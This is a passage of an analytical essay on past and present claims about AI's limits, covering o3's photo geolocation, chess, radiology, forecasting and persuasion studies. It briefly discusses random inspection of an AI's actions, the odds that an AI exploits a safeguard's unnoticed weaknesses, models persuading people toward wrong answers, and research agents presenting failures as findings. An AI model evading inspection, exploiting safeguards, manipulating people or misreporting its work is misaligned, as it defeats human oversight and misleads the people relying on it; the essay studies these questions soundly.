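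An agent can also choose plans that work whatever happens. A farmer who cannot predict the rain can build a reservoir, and a city can evacuate with three days' warning of a hurricane. A chess engine wins without knowing which replies its opponent will choose. An argument that a superintelligence could not achieve something because it could not predict every step therefore makes the same mistake as the bacterium's starvation proof, which ruled out one means and overlooked another. Limits on prediction do restrict an agent that must commit early and cannot correct course later, or one that faces people who change their behaviour in response to its forecasts.

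The weaker side can use unpredictability too. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win a third of the games and lose a third, however intelligent the opponent is. Inspectors could likewise use dice to choose one in ten of an AI's actions to examine. If the AI could neither see nor influence the dice, it could not know which actions would escape inspection. If it misbehaved 50 times, the chance that none of those actions would be inspected is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the inspectors would still have to recognise misbehaviour in the actions they examined.

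## Past claims about what AI could never do

Dice help an inspector because no amount of intelligence can predict a fair throw. Most claims about what AI will never do have had weaker support. People have made them for decades, along with promises of what AI would soon do, and enough time has passed to check many of these predictions.

*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins with an argument for distrusting claims of impossibility. A chimpanzee climbs a tree and feels safe from people because it cannot imagine arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Some writers on superintelligence think people make the same mistake when they call a feat physically impossible for an AI. Alexander also gives the sceptics' reply that the step from chimpanzees to humans may have been a one-time gain, because people can imagine far more than they can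 do. Nobody can build a starship, but people tell stories about them, so a superintelligence that built one would be doing something people had already imagined.

This reply treats imagining a result as the same as imagining a way to reach it. A chimpanzee in a tree can presumably imagine being caught, but it feels safe because it cannot think how anyone would do it. The tools on Alexander's list also differ in whether a chimpanzee could understand them after seeing them used. In 2019, chimpanzees at Belfast Zoo leaned a branch against a wall and climbed out, so a chimpanzee can understand a ladder even if it does not expect one. It would not understand a helicopter even after watching one land. An AI could surprise people in either way, but they would be in the chimpanzee's position only if they could not understand the surprise afterwards.

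### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Alexander first felt he was watching the helicopter when OpenAI's model o3 played GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a Google Street View picture was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown o3 a photograph of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some people suspected it had cheated, perhaps by reading location data stored in the file.

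Alexander therefore chose harder pictures. The first came from Street View, and the others were his own old photographs, which he had never put online. As a precaution, he saved screenshots of them to remove any hidden data and flipped them left to right. He also used Piper's long prompt, which told o3 how to proceed.

| Photograph | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
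| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

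The cues o3 gave were ordinary, such as the type of grass and the colour of the sky. It dated the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, partly from the graininess of the picture, which Alexander took in about 2005. It ranked the Mekong low because dams now trap the river's silt and have made the water bluer. When Alexander added that the photograph was from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a stretch in Cambodia.

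Alexander's readers got mixed results, which he collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tested o3 on ten photographs. Four answers were right or within about 3 kilometres, and three were wrong by more than 3,000 kilometres, including a scene in Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist spots, which people photograph often. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, and it fits both the Californian beach and the trail in Nepal.

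Controlled tests give a better idea of the skill. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), Goedecke had o3 guess where 200 photographs were taken. Its median error was 83 kilometres without Piper's elaborate prompt and 102 kilometres with it. The newer OpenAI models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of about 160 kilometres. The photographs were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but that would not explain why the prompt failed to help.

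Ordinary players do much worse. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience averaged between 1,720 and 3,751 kilometres from the target. Expert players are competitive with AI models. Willison (2025) describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat a strong player on points, though the player made the better guess in three rounds. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three of the best players in the world. The players named the right country 90%, 97% and 97% of the time, and the best model did so 91% of the time.

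### Ladder or helicopter?

Given these results, the helicopter is probably a poor comparison for o3. People already competed at working out locations from photographs, and the human champions are about as good as the models. Most people had underestimated how much information an ordinary photograph contains, and many had also underestimated what other people can do with it. Alexander's readers pointed him to Trevor Rainbolt, who has located photographs that show little more than blue sky, though nobody knows how many failures are missing from his published clips.

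Alexander was slightly reassured that o3 seemed to use cues people can understand, but o3's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues asked players and models to list the clues behind each guess, and scored how well the lists matched an expert's. The experts' lists scored about 57 out of 100 against one another, while the best model scored 44. The models often jumped to a conclusion and then justified it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. The experts' equal success is better evidence than o3's explanation that the task doesn't require a method people can't understand.

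The failures are hard to interpret too. A close-up of a lawn may contain a clue that o3 missed, or it may contain nothing that distinguishes Michigan from Oregon, in which case no mind could do better than guess from how common such lawns are in each state. One failed attempt is not enough to determine which is true, just as one person's failure to identify the beach in the photograph would not have shown that it was unidentifiable.

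One reader, Daniel Kang, argued that the result should surprise nobody, since OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like this, where a computer can check the answer. Alexander thought this plausible but noted that models with less of this training did almost as well. Goedecke points out that o3 had been available for two weeks before anyone noticed this skill, so people who say that a model cannot do something may be wrong about a model they already use.

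### Chess, radiology and the Mathematical Olympiad

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought this would take general intelligence, including the ability to step outside a task and look at it as a whole. He suggested that a program with general intelligence might not want to play, and imagined it replying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

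Hofstadter was wrong to assume that nothing could win at chess without the human ability to step outside the game. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, though it could not discuss poetry or even, as Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, work out whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. But Hofstadter had described something real about human thought. Kasparov had won an earlier match by working out where the program was weak, and Davis, writing after that match, took the win as proof that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense about the value of stepping outside the game. The players who beat the Go program KataGo by building rings used the same ability.

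According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. The chess master David Levy had made a more careful prediction in 1968, when he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but a computer beat him in 1989, so he would have been wrong if he had said "never".

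People have also expected too much of AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals were still short of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Even a program that reads one kind of scan well in a test still has to satisfy regulators, insurers and the hospital that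 would be liable for its mistakes.

Some forecasts come with probabilities, which makes them easier to judge. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, including experts in AI and other fields and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

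| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone does not show that the superforecasters reasoned badly. The four results together are stronger evidence that they did. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have underestimated all of them. *Artificial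 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

The people in the tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

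### Forecasting and persuasion

More recent doubts about AI concern tasks where people may already be close to the best possible performance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason was "irreducible error", the error that remains however well someone reasons, because the events are partly random.

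The idea is easiest to see with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, the score is (*q* − 1)² when it happens and *q*² when it does not, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p*, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, depends on how unpredictable the event is and how far the forecast is from the true probability. Better forecasting can reduce only the second part. For an event with a true chance of 70%, someone who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who correctly says 70% averages 0.21. If most political forecasts are like this, even a superintelligence could improve on good human forecasters only slightly.

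However, the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin that has landed has a 50% chance of being heads for someone who has not looked, and 0% or 100% for someone who has. People who have read the polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while an AI that has found a pattern in millions of other documents may be much more certain of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that people already extract nearly everything useful from the available evidence, but they offer this as their view, not as a measured result.

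The prediction about forecasting has held so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a more direct comparison from the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

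Bots have caught up very quickly, and nothing in these results shows that they will stop at the human level. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some support for a limit, since none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human and AI, reliably beat the market price they had seen before answering. But a market price already combines the judgement of many people, so it may be hard to beat even if much better forecasts are possible. Hurricane forecasters in 2018 also thought they might be near a limit, and AI has since gone well past it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI systems' scores should level off soon, even as the underlying models keep improving.

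Others misjudged how long progress would take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recalls that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which was much closer. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool because they seemed unable to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew that doubt in 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, after models had solved important open problems in mathematics. By then he was also working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

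Enthusiasts had been wrong in the meantime. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot tested on 177 questions about past events. In the comments under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a critic offered to bet that the bot would do worse on questions about the future, and asked how its makers had kept the answers out of its data. In the third quarter of that year, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of other bots by 11.3 points per question.

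The evidence on persuasion is less clear. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people followed Claude 46% of the time and human persuaders 35%. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on.

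People lost money if they believed Claude, but they thought they were choosing the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind harder cases of getting people to act against their own interests, such as persuading someone to do something dangerous. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants without special training. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026, so the prediction about persuasion remains open.

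### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had shifted their attention to a broader division, between verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and open-ended ones, where a person has to judge it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two kinds of task. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and so to set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not regard this delay as permanent, and see it as a reason to look for safe ways to speed up trials.

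Their main evidence on open-ended work comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and additional computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

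The agents did all the programming without help but showed poor judgement. They tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

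Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities, has had similar results. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. In one test, experts and AI models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and related subjects. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any task in a demanding test of legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative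 writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but thinks the slower ones are only a couple of years behind.

These positions can be reconciled. If scores on verifiable tasks rise from 40 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 10 to 40, the gap grows from 30 points to 50, even though the open-ended scores have quadrupled. Todd has the better evidence about the direction of progress, and his examples count against treating open-ended work as a permanent barrier. Kapoor and colleagues show more convincingly that the agents they tested could not yet be trusted with a whole research project. They do not claim that AI will never be able to do one, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models, which will provide more evidence about the trend than two papers can.

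### Which reasons have held up

Comparing the reasons behind the claims above is more useful than counting how many failed, because the claims are not a random sample.

| Year | Claim | Kind of reason, stated or implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No computer will beat Levy within ten years | No example so far | Correct |
| 1979 | No program built only for chess will beat everyone | Missing human trait | Wrong since 1997 |
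| 2016 | Hospitals will soon not need new radiologists | Rapid progress, ignoring institutions | Wrong so far |
| 2022 | AI is very unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 | No example so far | Wrong |
| 2025 | Language models may be the wrong tool for forecasting | Missing human trait | Withdrawn |
| 2025 | AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting | Suspected natural limit | Holding |
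| 2025 | AI will not clearly beat them at persuasion against self-interest | Suspected natural limit | Undecided |
| 2026 | Institutions will set the pace of AI's effects | Slow institutions | Too early to judge |

Reasons that rest on a theorem or a law of physics have held up best. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method can trisect every angle with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, so no AI will find one. But such a reason supports only what the theorem covers. In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine could equal the human mind. For any consistent set of formal rules that includes arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove, and Lucas thought a person could always see that it was true. But a person can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and they may not know that for a complicated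 machine. The theorem is correct, but Lucas's argument also needed an assumption about people, just as the bacterium's starvation proof needed one about hearts.

Arguments that AI cannot do a task because it lacks some human trait have a poor record. They are based on how people do the task and on the assumption that nothing can do it differently. Chess did not require a wish to talk about poetry, and a trait that a task does require may turn up in later systems, as de Neufville found. To make such an argument well, one would have to show that the task cannot be done without the trait, which is much harder than showing that people rely on it.

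The fact that AI has never done something is a good reason to predict that it won't do it soon, but a bad reason to predict that it won't do it in the long term. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. But if a barrier has a 10% chance of falling each year, a prediction that it will last another year is right 90% of the time, while a prediction that it will last twenty years is right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Levy's bet and the Olympiad forecasts relied on similar reasoning, but AI improved much faster after 2022 than chess programs did in the 1970s.

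Slow institutions explain what happened to radiologists better than any weakness in the software. Arguments based on institutional delay have held up well over periods of about a decade. But such delay limits what AI changes without limiting what it can do, and governments and companies can remove the obstacle if they want to. It also offers little protection against an AI that acts without permission or criminals who use one, since neither has to wait for a regulator.

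### Why the failures are easier to remember

Events can disprove a claim that AI will never do something, but only a proof can confirm it, because AI might still do it later. Any list of "never" claims that events have settled will therefore contain only failures, however sensible most such claims were. Claims with a deadline, like Levy's, can turn out right or wrong, so they test judgement more fairly.

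People also repeat the claims that failed more often than those that held up. Hofstadter's imaginary program that prefers poetry makes a good story, but few people retell the story of a chess master who won a bet because no computer beat him. If 90 out of 100 dated claims about AI's limits were right, and people remembered half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, they would remember about five failures and two successes and conclude that most sceptics had been wrong.

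The numbers in that example are invented, and the true proportion is unknown. Tournaments help because their organisers record every question before anyone knows the answer. The 2022 tournament included 172 questions, of which 38 had been settled when the Forecasting Research Institute published its results. The tournament's record includes both the embarrassing Olympiad forecasts and the many cases in which little changed. A forecaster's good record should not settle every argument, however, because accuracy on the short-term questions had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

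### When "it would find a way" is not an answer

People can also misuse the chimpanzee argument by answering every reason why an AI could not do something with the claim that a superintelligence would find a way. No evidence could then count against any claim about what AI will do, even the claim that it will trisect every angle with a compass and straightedge, which is mathematically impossible. By Bayes' rule, a belief that fits every possible result equally well gains no support from any of them.

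The answer that an AI would find a way has some force when there are many routes to the same result. If a safeguard has 50 weaknesses its designers missed, and an AI has an independent 2% chance of exploiting each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five such weaknesses, it is only about 10%. Anyone who gives this answer is assuming something about how many routes exist and how likely each is to work, and should be prepared to defend that assumption.

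A proof that a result is impossible by any method should count decisively against the claim that an AI could achieve it. So should a shortage of something every method needs, such as energy, time or information. Repeated failure by capable people or AI systems that are seriously trying should count less. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. But this estimate applies only to people or systems like those that tried, and a more capable one might succeed on the first attempt.

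If a skill stops improving while models get better at everything else, that is further evidence of a limit. One disappointing result is not enough. GPT-5.5's weaker geolocation, for example, may only mean that OpenAI trained it for other things. Several model generations without progress, despite determined efforts to improve the skill, would be much more persuasive.

If stronger minds routinely act in ways that weaker ones cannot understand, as the helicopter version of the argument claims, then in fields where AI exceeds people, it should already be succeeding in ways that remain baffling to them. But experts can explain much of what chess and Go programs do, and specialists can usually understand a new AI proof, though they may need time. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because today's systems may be much closer to people than people are to chimpanzees.

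Both sides could commit to predictions before the next results arrive. Persuasion would be a good subject, because researchers could give volunteers £100 and ask an AI to talk them into handing it over for nothing, without involving a charity or lying about what they would get. Trained salespeople would try the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that successive models would do about as well as the salespeople, while someone who expects superhuman persuasion should expect the models to do better. If several much stronger models failed to do better, that person should become less confident rather than simply reply that the next one would succeed.
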